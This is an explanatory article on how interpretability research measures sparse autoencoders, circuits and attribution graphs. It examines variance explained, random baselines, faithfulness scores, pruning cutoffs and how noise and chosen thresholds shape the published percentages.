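Suppose there are only two tokens. On the first, the activations' squared distance from the mean is 90 and the copy's squared error is 9. On the second, the squared distance is 10 and the squared error is 5. The first formula gives 1 − 7 ÷ 50, or 86%. The second gives 1 − (0.1 + 0.5) ÷ 2, or 70%, which is lower because this formula gives more weight to tokens close to the mean.

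Stefan Heimersheim, a researcher at Apollo Research, pointed out the difference in 2025 after mixing up the two definitions in a comparison. The first is standard in statistics, but two packages for SAEs, SAELens and SAEBench, used the second. Heimersheim found the two roughly proportional within a layer, so researchers can rank SAEs with either, as long as they all use the same one.

### Clustering as a baseline

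Heimersheim tested whether a high score means that activations are sums of features by using k-means clustering as a comparison. K-means sorts activations into groups and replaces each activation with the average of its group. It is like an SAE with exactly one active feature per token, and it can't represent a combination of two ideas unless that combination has its own group.

The model was Pythia-70M, whose layers output 512 numbers per token. The clusters explained this much of the variance:

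| | 4,096 clusters | 16,384 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 86% | 87% |
| Layer 4 | 72% | 75% |

Heimersheim's first version reported that clustering explained up to 90% of the variance and that only SAEs with more than 100 active features could match it. It used the first definition for the clusters but took the SAEs' scores from Neuronpedia, which used the second. The variance calculation also contained a smaller mistake. After the correction, clustering did about as well as SAEs of the original design but less well than stronger SAEs, which often explain over 90%.

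Heimersheim concluded that the corrected result is not evidence for or against SAEs. The SAEs' scores rose steadily with the number of active features, and clustering scored about what that trend would give for an SAE with one active feature. This was a weekend experiment on one small model, and Heimersheim thought the SAEs in the comparison might be weak.

If the activations were spread evenly in all 512 directions, like random noise, 4,096 clusters could in theory explain at most about 3% of the variance. Real activations are much more regular, and many methods can take advantage of that. One method handled the 100 directions of greatest variation separately and clustered what was left, which explained 94% of the variance in layer 3 and 86% in layer 4. An SAE that explains 85% has therefore found some regularity, but not necessarily the features that the model uses.

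### Synthetic data with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding together about 20 of them in varying strengths. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, matching the artificial data.

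A true feature counted as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of some SAE feature. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the more realistic version of the test, where a few features were common and most were rare, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%.

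The gap was larger in a simpler version where all features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it allows exactly 20 active features on every input. BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, which leaves more room for other solutions.

The 7–9% figure understates how well the three designs did, because it counts every feature equally. Korznikov and colleagues report that the SAEs recovered almost only the most common features. If they recovered exactly the most common 8%, those features would account for about 55% of all the times that any feature is active, and TopK's 43% would account for about 99%. Measured this way, recovery is much closer to the variance explained. BatchTopK still found almost nothing in the simpler version,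 where it recovered 3 features.

The 0.8 is another cutoff. It is well above chance, since the best match among 3,200 random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.3. A lower cutoff would give higher percentages, but the main result probably doesn't depend on it. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic test with correlated features, and averaged the best cosine similarity for each true feature without any cutoff:

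| Design (20 active features) | Variance explained | Average best cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 90% | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 84% | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 80% | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 77% | 0.31 |

Here variance explained ranks the designs correctly but doesn't show how far apart they are. It is more useful for choosing between SAEs than for telling whether the chosen one has found the true features.

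### SAEs with frozen random parts

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with three baselines that each keep part of the SAE random. Most of the results are for a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features per SAE.

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions keep their random starting values. Training adjusts only the encoder, which decides when each feature is active.
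- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random. Training adjusts the thresholds for activity and the directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The paper used three tests besides variance explained. In the interpretability test, which was much like EleutherAI's detection score, GPT-4o-mini described a feature and then guessed which of 100 passages would activate it (half did). The probing test picked the single feature that best identifies a concept, such as a positive review, and measured its accuracy. The editing test swapped some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", after which the model should place Paris in Japan but still output French as the language spoken there.

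In their summary, the baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for normal SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But these figures come from different baselines. The detailed results for the BatchTopK design are less even:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
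| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but does badly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but does worse at probing. Across two models, two designs and three layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per SAE, so some real differences may have gone undetected. "Close to" would be more accurate than "match" for most of these results.

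The scores should also be compared with what guessing or doing nothing would get. Guessing gets 0.5 on probing, so the fully trained SAE is 0.22 above chance and the soft-frozen one is 0.16 above, or 72% as much. The editing score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing should also get about 0.5. One of the frozen decoders for Llama-3-8B failed completely, with a variance explained of 0.000 and probing at chance, but it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same design. On that model, the editing test can hardly distinguish a working SAE from a broken one, so similar editing scores are weak evidence that two SAEs work equally well.

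The test worked better on the middle layer of Gemma. The soft-frozen decoder scored as far above 0.5 as the fully trained SAE did, while the frozen encoder got about two thirds as far and the frozen decoder only a quarter. The claim that random features are as good for editing as trained ones therefore depends on the soft-frozen decoder.

### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

A cosine similarity cutoff of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that space are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. Turning a random direction 37 degrees towards a meaningful one can raise their similarity to about 0.6.

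Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any soft-frozen direction could reach a given true feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. That rules out an exact match, but a direction can still get much closer to a feature than chance would allow. Under the 0.8 cutoff from the synthetic test, a soft-frozen SAE could recover essentially no features, while under a cutoff of 0.6 it could in principle recover any of them.

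They also tried stricter limits. The third column is calculated for a target at right angles to the starting direction:

| Minimum similarity to random start | Largest turn | Highest possible similarity to target | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
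| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0° | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little probing and editing change between 0.80 and 0.95, but the step from 0.95 to fully frozen is more revealing. Removing the last 18 degrees of movement lowers variance explained from 0.69 to 0.43 and editing from 0.68 to 0.56. Small learned adjustments to tens of thousands of directions seem to account for much of both scores, so the soft-frozen decoder is not a random baseline in the ordinary sense. Probing scores barely depend on whether the directions can move, because with so many features to choose from, one will often track a concept by luck.

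Another problem with the interpretability result is that the test uses only the activations, which come from the encoder, and both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE's score of 0.88 therefore describes features whose activation patterns were trained. The frozen encoder is a better test of random activation patterns, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. This percentage also depends on a cutoff, and it is far below what an average of 0.9 suggests for the normal SAE, but it shows that some random patterns are easy to describe.

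The soft-frozen results do support a narrower conclusion, that an SAE can score well on variance explained well before it has settled on its features. A normal SAE reached 0.80 after 5% of its training steps, when most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. Its final score was 0.86. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design.

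### SAEs trained on random networks

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. If an SAE finds equally good features in a model that has learned nothing, the features may reflect the text rather than anything the model does with it.

Bricken and colleagues tried this in 2023 by shuffling the numbers within each weight matrix of their one-layer model. Many of the resulting features were active on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of computer code and similar text, and the team could not find an interpretation of them that made much sense. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

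In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomised the models in three ways: using the weights from before training, drawing new weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, and drawing new weights in this way but keeping the trained embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers with which a model first represents a token. They scored 100 features from each SAE by fuzzing.

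In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Variance explained was often similar too. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower. Loss recovered wasn't useful for comparing trained and random versions, because a random model predicts text very poorly with or without the SAE.

In a further control that helps explain the result, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random embedding every time a token appeared, and fuzzing scores fell almost to chance. In the other random models, each token always starts from the same embedding. The random layers scramble it consistently, so an SAE can still find a feature for "trainers" or "papers".

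Such features are easy to describe in principle. One feature from a random model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model that wrote the descriptions missed this and called it a feature for people or things with authority. You can't tell from the average score whether the features respond to words or to ideas.

Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that is active on only one token has zero entropy. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some features were both widely spread and well explained. In random models, entropy was usually lower and did not rise in the same way, and the most widely spread features tended to have the worst explanations. This is good evidence that training produces features that random networks lack. Heap and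 colleagues say they dispute only that an average interpretability score can prove this. Entropy alone cannot prove it either, since the features in their noise control had high entropy but were meaningless.

A high interpretability score is also weak evidence that an SAE is useful. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and tested how well their features could steer a model's writing towards a concept. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.30, so, ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a random pair steered better about 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues used only the features that most affected the model's confidence, which steered much better, the correlation was about zero.

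### Scores based on labelled concepts

Some newer scores do separate trained SAEs from untrained ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) started from concepts that people had already labelled in pictures, instead of asking a language model to describe each feature. The pictures were bird photographs with labels such as "striped breast" and everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object.

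The first score, MATCHScore, measures how well the best-matching feature, or group of up to three features, fits each label. It is the F1 score between the pictures that activate the features and the pictures that have the label, averaged over all the labels. The second, TAPAScore, uses pairs of pictures that differ by one edit, such as a bird with a plain breast and the same bird with a spotted one. The matching features should switch on when the edit adds the concept and off when it removes it.

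The second test can catch mistakes that the first would miss. One feature matched the label "sports ball", but the four pictures that activated it most were all about tennis, and one of them had no visible ball. Removing the ball from a picture would show whether the feature responds to the ball or to the tennis court.

When Klotz and colleagues replaced trained SAEs with an untrained one, MATCHScore fell clearly and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Three existing scores distinguished trained from untrained SAEs less well. One hardly changed on either set of pictures, another hardly changed on the bird pictures, and the third was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. But an untrained SAE is an easier baseline to beat than a soft-frozen one, which has a trained encoder.

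MATCHScore still needs a correction for accidental matches. An untrained SAE scored higher the more features it had, because a larger set of features contains more of these matches. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Even after this correction, the two scores can move in opposite directions as the number of features grows. For TopK SAEs on the bird pictures, MATCHScore mostly rose up to 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply.

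These scores take far more preparation than variance explained. Someone has to label every concept in advance, and an image model has to change only one thing in each picture. For the everyday scenes, Klotz and colleagues generated 9,000 edited pairs and kept 2,534. People rejected 36% of the pairs that passed an automatic check, mostly because part of the object was still there. The tests covered two vision models and SAEs with at most 4,096 features, so they do not show whether the approach would work for language models, where concepts are harder to list and to edit one at a time.

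MATCHScore also has a different denominator, since it averages over the labelled concepts rather than the SAE's features. A feature with a clear meaning cannot raise the score if nobody labelled its concept, and meaningless features do not lower it, however many there are, if the labelled concepts still have good matches. A high score would show that the SAE has features for the concepts on the list, but not what share of its features are interpretable.

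## Circuits and attribution graphs: the share of a behaviour or of prompts explained

Even a complete list of well-described features would not explain how a model combines them to produce an answer. To explain that, researchers look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts that supposedly each carry out one task. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains when researchers ablate the rest of the network.

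The best-known circuit has a published faithfulness of 87%, but running the same test in another reasonable way gives a figure well above 100%. Later researchers have tried to avoid such problems by testing many circuit sizes, explaining one prompt at a time, or splitting up the model's parameters, but each approach removes some arbitrary choices and adds others.

### The indirect-object circuit

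Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured performance with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. The logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the wrong one, so the model typically gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John".

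The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which move information from one token to another. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice. In response, others steer attention away from "John", so that a third group copies "Mary" to the output.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all heads outside it with their averages on similar sentences that had three unrelated names. These averages keep the information that a name comes next, but not which name. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, which is 87% of the original.

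The same result looks different on other scales. These rough calculations start from the average logit differences:

| Measure | Full model | Circuit | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3.56 | 3.10 | 87% |
| How many times likelier "Mary" is than "John" | 35 | 22 | 63% |
| Probability of "Mary" if only the two names are possible | 97.2% | 95.7% | 98% |

The 87% also doesn't mean that the 26 heads produce most of the behaviour on their own, because Wang and colleagues left all of the model's neurons in place. They found that the model could not do the task without the neurons after the first layer.

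Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit whose logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. Judged by faithfulness alone, it is the better explanation, but it leaves out heads that matter, including some that work against the right answer and others that are backups. When they ablated the three main heads that copy the name, the backups took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

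They therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still perform alike. The 26-head circuit did well when they removed heads at random, and the smaller circuit did much worse. But when they searched for the most damaging set of heads to remove, the gap between the 26-head circuit and the model grew to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A circuit that closely matches the model under normal conditions can therefore differ greatly from it when certain heads are removed.

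### How the ablation method changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then varied the test of the indirect-object circuit:

| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Much higher |
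| Use activations from another sentence instead of averages | Lower |
| Stop distinguishing between positions in the sentence | Lower |
| Calculate the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that mention the right name second | Higher than with the right name first |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence before averaging | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so ablating all other connections tests their claim most closely. That test gave a median score well over 100%. A score above 100% is no better than 100%, because it means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so the circuit is missing something that weakens this preference in the full model.

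The last row of the table comes from a few extreme sentences. If the full model's output favours the right name by 0.01 and the circuit's output favours it by 2, the circuit scores 20,000% on that sentence. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even the middle half of the sentences had scores spanning up to 50 percentage points. The average is therefore good partly because sentences where the circuit overshoots cancel out sentences where it undershoots.

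Miller and colleagues argue that often no ablation method is correct in itself, because the method helps define the task. When ablation replaces activations with their averages, the circuit only has to choose between names. Zero ablation would also require the circuit to include the parts that make the model output a name.

Whether a connection belongs in a circuit can depend on the method used to ablate it. Researchers demonstrated this on a tiny model compiled from a known program, so they knew what every connection did. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys that information, so by that method the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing its activations with those from another input preserves the positions, so by that method it does not belong. Researchers who disagree about the right circuit may therefore both be correct about the model.

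The zero point can also depend on the ablation method. In another task, a model recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues replaced all the model's activations with averages, it was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about another athlete, it was never right, because the other athlete always played a different sport. A circuit with 33% accuracy therefore does no better than the fully ablated model under the first method, but clearly better under the second.

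Researchers also choose the size of the circuit, often by setting a cutoff. Automatic methods estimate how much each component affects the task and keep those above the cutoff. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) used this approach to build circuits from SAE features. One circuit had a faithfulness of 3.48, or 348%, and another had 0.07. Lowering the cutoff brought faithfulness closer to 1, but not steadily, so the score at one cutoff is a poor predictor of the score at the next.

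### Faithfulness at ten circuit sizes

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, avoid choosing one size. A method ranks the model's connections by importance, and the benchmark tests ten circuits that keep from 0.1% to 100% of them. For each circuit it calculates

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) ÷ (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

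The score is a logit difference, and the ablations use activations from a partner input, such as the same question with a different answer. Plotting faithfulness against the share of connections kept gives a curve, which the benchmark summarises in two ways:

- **Circuit performance ratio (CPR):** the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- **Circuit-model distance (CMD):** the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. Zero is best.

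CPR and CMD differ when a circuit outperforms the model. A faithfulness of 1.5 raises CPR but counts as an error of 0.5 in CMD. CPR is therefore better for finding the parts that help with a task, and CMD for explaining what the model does, including the effects of parts that make it worse.

Averaging over sizes doesn't remove the choice of how much each size should count. The benchmark joins its ten points with straight lines and measures the area on an ordinary scale, so half of the area comes from circuits with more than half of the connections. Suppose that a circuit recovers nothing until it reaches a certain size on the benchmark's list, and everything from then on:

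| Connections needed | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A circuit with 1% of the connections is far easier to study than one with 10%, but their scores are close. On a logarithmic scale, which gives every tenfold change in size the same weight, the gap would be about a third of the range. In the last row, a useless ranking gets a CMD of 0.75, not 1, which agrees with the scores of 0.68 to 0.75 for random rankings.

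Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that no measure of performance is perfect and that the choice of partner inputs largely defines the task. To compare circuits made of connections with circuits made of whole components, they chose to count each component as all of its outgoing connections, which makes component circuits large and lowers their scores.

The choice of ablation also matters. One method estimates the effect of replacing each connection's activations. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, it had a CMD of 0.03 when it used activations from the partner inputs and 0.28 when it used averages. But the benchmark tests circuits with partner inputs, which favours the first version. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit and measured how well each method ranked the true connections above the others. On that test, where 1 is perfect and guessing gets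 0.5, the version with averages did slightly better, at 0.78 against 0.73.

The benchmark is most useful for comparing methods. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (November 2025) that three teams had tried eight methods for finding circuits, and that combining several methods brought notable gains. As with loss recovered, a circuit can score well even if no one has described what its parts do.

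A separate part of the benchmark does test descriptions. Researchers propose a step in the model's reasoning, such as remembering the answer to a multiple-choice question, and say which features represent it. They then swap those features between two questions and check whether the output changes as predicted. Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features generally did no better than plain neurons on this test. The comparison can depend on whether the score is an average across layers or comes from the best layer. For one step in the model Gemma-2-2B, SAE features succeeded 70% of the time on average and 89% in the best layer. Swapping all of a layer's activations, without picking out any features, succeeded 63% of the time on average but 100% in the best layer.

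### Attribution graphs and error nodes

A circuit describes how a model does a task in general, while Anthropic's attribution graphs describe how it produced one token in response to one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a substitute for the model's neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles an SAE, but it imitates the neurons' calculation instead of copying their activations. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the neurons' output at that layer and every later one. The replacement model is the original model with this substitute in place of its neurons.

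Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features. Its top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. To exclude "boring" tokens, they tested only those that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Including easy tokens would probably raise the figure. For example, if easy tokens made up 40% of the test and the replacement model matched the original on 95% of them, the overall match rate would be 68%.

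In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the same approach reached 59% token accuracy on GPT-2 small. The researchers made a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. The most influential feature for the answer "18" seemed to be about larger numbers. But when they changed the starting year, the feature still favoured high numbers in general, even favouring 62 when the starting year ended in 90. Someone who saw only the first graph would have had more reason to think it was a "greater than" feature.

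A replacement model that is wrong half of the time can't reliably explain the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt. They add fixed amounts, called error nodes, to make up for everything the features got wrong, and they keep the original model's attention patterns. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, but it would do so even if the features were useless, because the error nodes would supply whatever was missing.

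The quality of a graph therefore depends on how much of the output comes through features rather than error nodes. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes has an explanation. The replacement score is stricter and measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced all the way back to the prompt. For one example prompt, the scores were:

| Type of transcoder (10 million features) | Completeness | Replacement |
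|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate one for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two types score almost equally on completeness because completeness is measured for each step separately. If 80% of every step has an explanation, a chain of two steps is 64% explained and a chain of four is 41%. Cross-layer transcoders have shorter chains. In another example, their chains averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for the other type. Raising 0.80 and 0.78 to those powers gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the replacement scores in the table.

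### Pruning cutoffs

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. By default they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the connections responsible for about 98% of what remains. They describe these cutoffs as "arbitrary" and say they chose them by hand to keep the graphs readable. For one prompt, they published the effect of changing the cutoff for nodes:

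| Influence kept | Nodes in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph small enough to read in one sitting is less complete. Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 27 lowers its completeness by a third.

Most readers see even simpler diagrams, in which researchers have grouped similar features by hand and left out parts they consider obvious, such as features for "this is a math problem". Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the output these simplified versions explain, so the completeness scores do not apply to the diagrams.

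The scores also leave out attention, because the graphs use the original attention patterns without explaining them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because a feature marked "B" as the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. A graph can therefore have few error nodes and still omit the step that people most want explained.

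To check whether the graphs describe the real model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features one at a time in 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs, which is good evidence that the graphs contain information about the model. However, when they compared larger sets of changes in the two models, the effects were similar one layer later but increasingly different in later layers.

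### "About a quarter of the prompts"

In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They write that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and that this share is difficult to quantify precisely.

This is a count claim with a subjective cutoff. The researchers who developed the method judged the results themselves, on prompts they chose. They gave the estimate without saying how many prompts they tried or what counted as "satisfying". If 10 of 40 graphs were satisfying, chance alone would give a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 40%. With 100 of 400, it would be about 21% to 29%.

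The choice of prompts could affect the success rate more than chance does. If the researchers mostly tried prompts that suited their method, the rate would probably be lower for a random sample of what people ask Claude, and if they mostly tried difficult ones, it would probably be higher. A stricter standard, such as requiring an experiment to confirm each explanation, would lower the rate.

The 25% figure is a share of prompts, not of the model's workings. Lindsey and colleagues warn that even their successful examples capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, and they say that the published examples are a biased sample. The graphs therefore probably explain far less than 25% of Haiku's computation, but nobody has measured the share.

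Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and its graph includes features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, regardless of how often the method succeeds on other prompts.

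The method's failures are harder to interpret than its successes. In about half of the poems they studied, Lindsey and colleagues found features for a rhyming word that were active before the model began the line. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or it may have planned using features that the transcoder missed. The 50% therefore measures how often the method finds planning, and the model may plan more often than that.

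### Splitting up the parameters

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (May 2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire and elsewhere split a language model's parameters into pieces instead of training a substitute with a different structure. The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, a little over half as many as GPT-2 small.

A layer's parameters form matrices, which are grids of numbers. The method writes each matrix as a sum of simpler matrices called subcomponents, each of which detects one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. A second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training minimises the number of subcomponents needed to keep the model's output the same.

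The subcomponents and a remainder always add up exactly to the original parameters. Like the exact match of an attribution graph, this alone is not evidence of a good explanation, because the remainder could contain anything. But an attribution graph reproduces the output only with its error nodes, while Bushnaq and colleagues train the model to work without the remainder.

Bushnaq and colleagues also avoid choosing a single ablation method. If a subcomponent is unnecessary for a token, removing all or part of it should not change the output, whichever other unnecessary subcomponents are also fully or partly removed. There are far too many combinations to test, and random tests would miss rare failures. For example, if the output changes only when 20 particular subcomponents are all missing, and each test removes each subcomponent with a probability of one half, only about one test in a million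 would remove all 20. They therefore search during training for the combinations that change the output most. This is a much harder test to pass than a single average, though the search can still miss the worst case.

The main result compares the subcomponents with transcoders and does not give a percentage of the model understood. For a given number of active parts, the subcomponents reproduced the model's behaviour more accurately than either cross-layer or per-layer transcoders, and they were about as easy to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues also used their understanding of the subcomponents to change how the model predicts emoticons, which is more direct evidence that the subcomponents work as described.

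Comparing the number of active parts depends on what counts as one part. A subcomponent consists of two lists of numbers, one for what it detects and one for what it writes. In a four-layer model, a cross-layer feature in the first layer can have five lists, one for what it detects and one for what it writes to each layer. The subcomponents also cover attention, which transcoders leave in its original form. Two explanations with the same number of active parts may therefore differ in how simple they are and in how much of the model they explain.

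## What the cases share, and better ways to report the same data

In each of the six cases, the researchers reduced a range of scores or losses to a single figure, using a cutoff or a zero point that they had to choose.

| Case | Unit | Score | Cutoff or zero point | Reason given | Null baseline for the figure | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Convolutional channel | IoU | 0.04 | None | Randomly rotated layer | 80% fewer unique detectors after rotation |
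| CLIP-Dissect | Convolutional channel | Fit of a word to the top pictures | 0.16 | Neurons above it had an average human rating of 0.75 | None | 69.7% and 77.8% interpretable |
| GPT-2 XL | Neuron | Correlation of predicted and real activations | 0.8 | Covers "most" of the strongest activity | None | About 0.3% well explained |
| One-layer model | Block of 512 neurons | Loss recovered | All neurons set to zero | An appendix warns that it may flatter the result | None | 79% |
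| Gemma-2-2B | One layer's activations | Variance explained | Always giving the average | Standard definition | SAE with partly random directions (0.79) | 0.85 |
| Indirect-object circuit | 26 attention heads | Logit difference | No preference for either name | Natural zero of the score | None | 87% |

Bau and colleagues needed the 0.04 cutoff only to compare networks and layers. Oikarinen and Weng wanted an absolute share, and theirs is the only cutoff in the table that comes from a separate measurement. Bricken and colleagues warned readers not to take the 79% too seriously, but a later article still called AI "70% interpretable".

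### Levels, trends and rankings

Suppose the scores of a layer's units follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Then 75% of the units score above 0.4, 50% above 0.5 and 25% above 0.6. Near the middle, raising the cutoff by 0.01 removes almost 3% of all units. In the upper tail, the share changes by fewer percentage points but by a larger factor. For example, lowering the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.75 more than doubles the share, from 2.3% to 4.8%.

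Rankings can be much more stable than the percentages. One network ranks above another at every cutoff if the curves showing the share of units above each cutoff never cross. This is the case when the scores in both networks follow bell curves with different means and the same spread. The ranking can reverse when the spreads differ. Suppose a second network has a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Its share is smaller than the first network's at cutoffs below 0.575 and larger at cutoffs above that. At 0.4 its share is 58%, compared with 75% for the first network, and at 0.8 it is 8%, compared with 2%.

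The six cases support comparisons better than they support percentages of interpretable neurons. These comparisons include Bricken and colleagues' ratings of features against neurons, the trend across layers that Khan and colleagues found, and the rotation test.

A percentage can also be repeatable without being meaningful. When Bau and colleagues retrained AlexNet from different random starting weights, they got similar numbers of detectors each time. This is good evidence that the count wasn't a chance result of one training run, but it doesn't show whether 0.04 is the right cutoff.

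### How noise inflates a rare top group

Measured scores also contain noise, which comes from the choice of test inputs, the wording of the description and mistakes by the person or model doing the scoring. Noise spreads the scores out. If it is independent of the true scores and also follows a bell curve, the shares in the example become:

| Cutoff | No noise | Noise half as large as the true spread | Noise as large as the true spread |
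|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75% | 72% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 2.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% |

The share of units with measured scores above 0.8 more than triples, although no unit has become easier to explain. Only about 18% of the units in this group have true scores above 0.8. The group's measured scores average 0.90, while its true scores average 0.70.

In the last column, half of the variation in scores is noise. This amount is realistic, since van der Ben and colleagues could not attribute roughly half of the variation in simulation scores to lasting differences between features.

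Researchers can estimate the noise by scoring every unit twice, on separate sets of inputs. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, about half of the variation is noise. This method catches only noise that differs between the two rounds, so a judge that makes the same mistake both times will look reliable.

### The whole distribution, next to a null baseline

The simplest remedy is to publish every score, or at least a curve showing the share of units above each cutoff. OpenAI released its scores for GPT-2 XL, so other researchers could count the neurons above 0.7 as well as 0.8, which they could not have done from an average alone.

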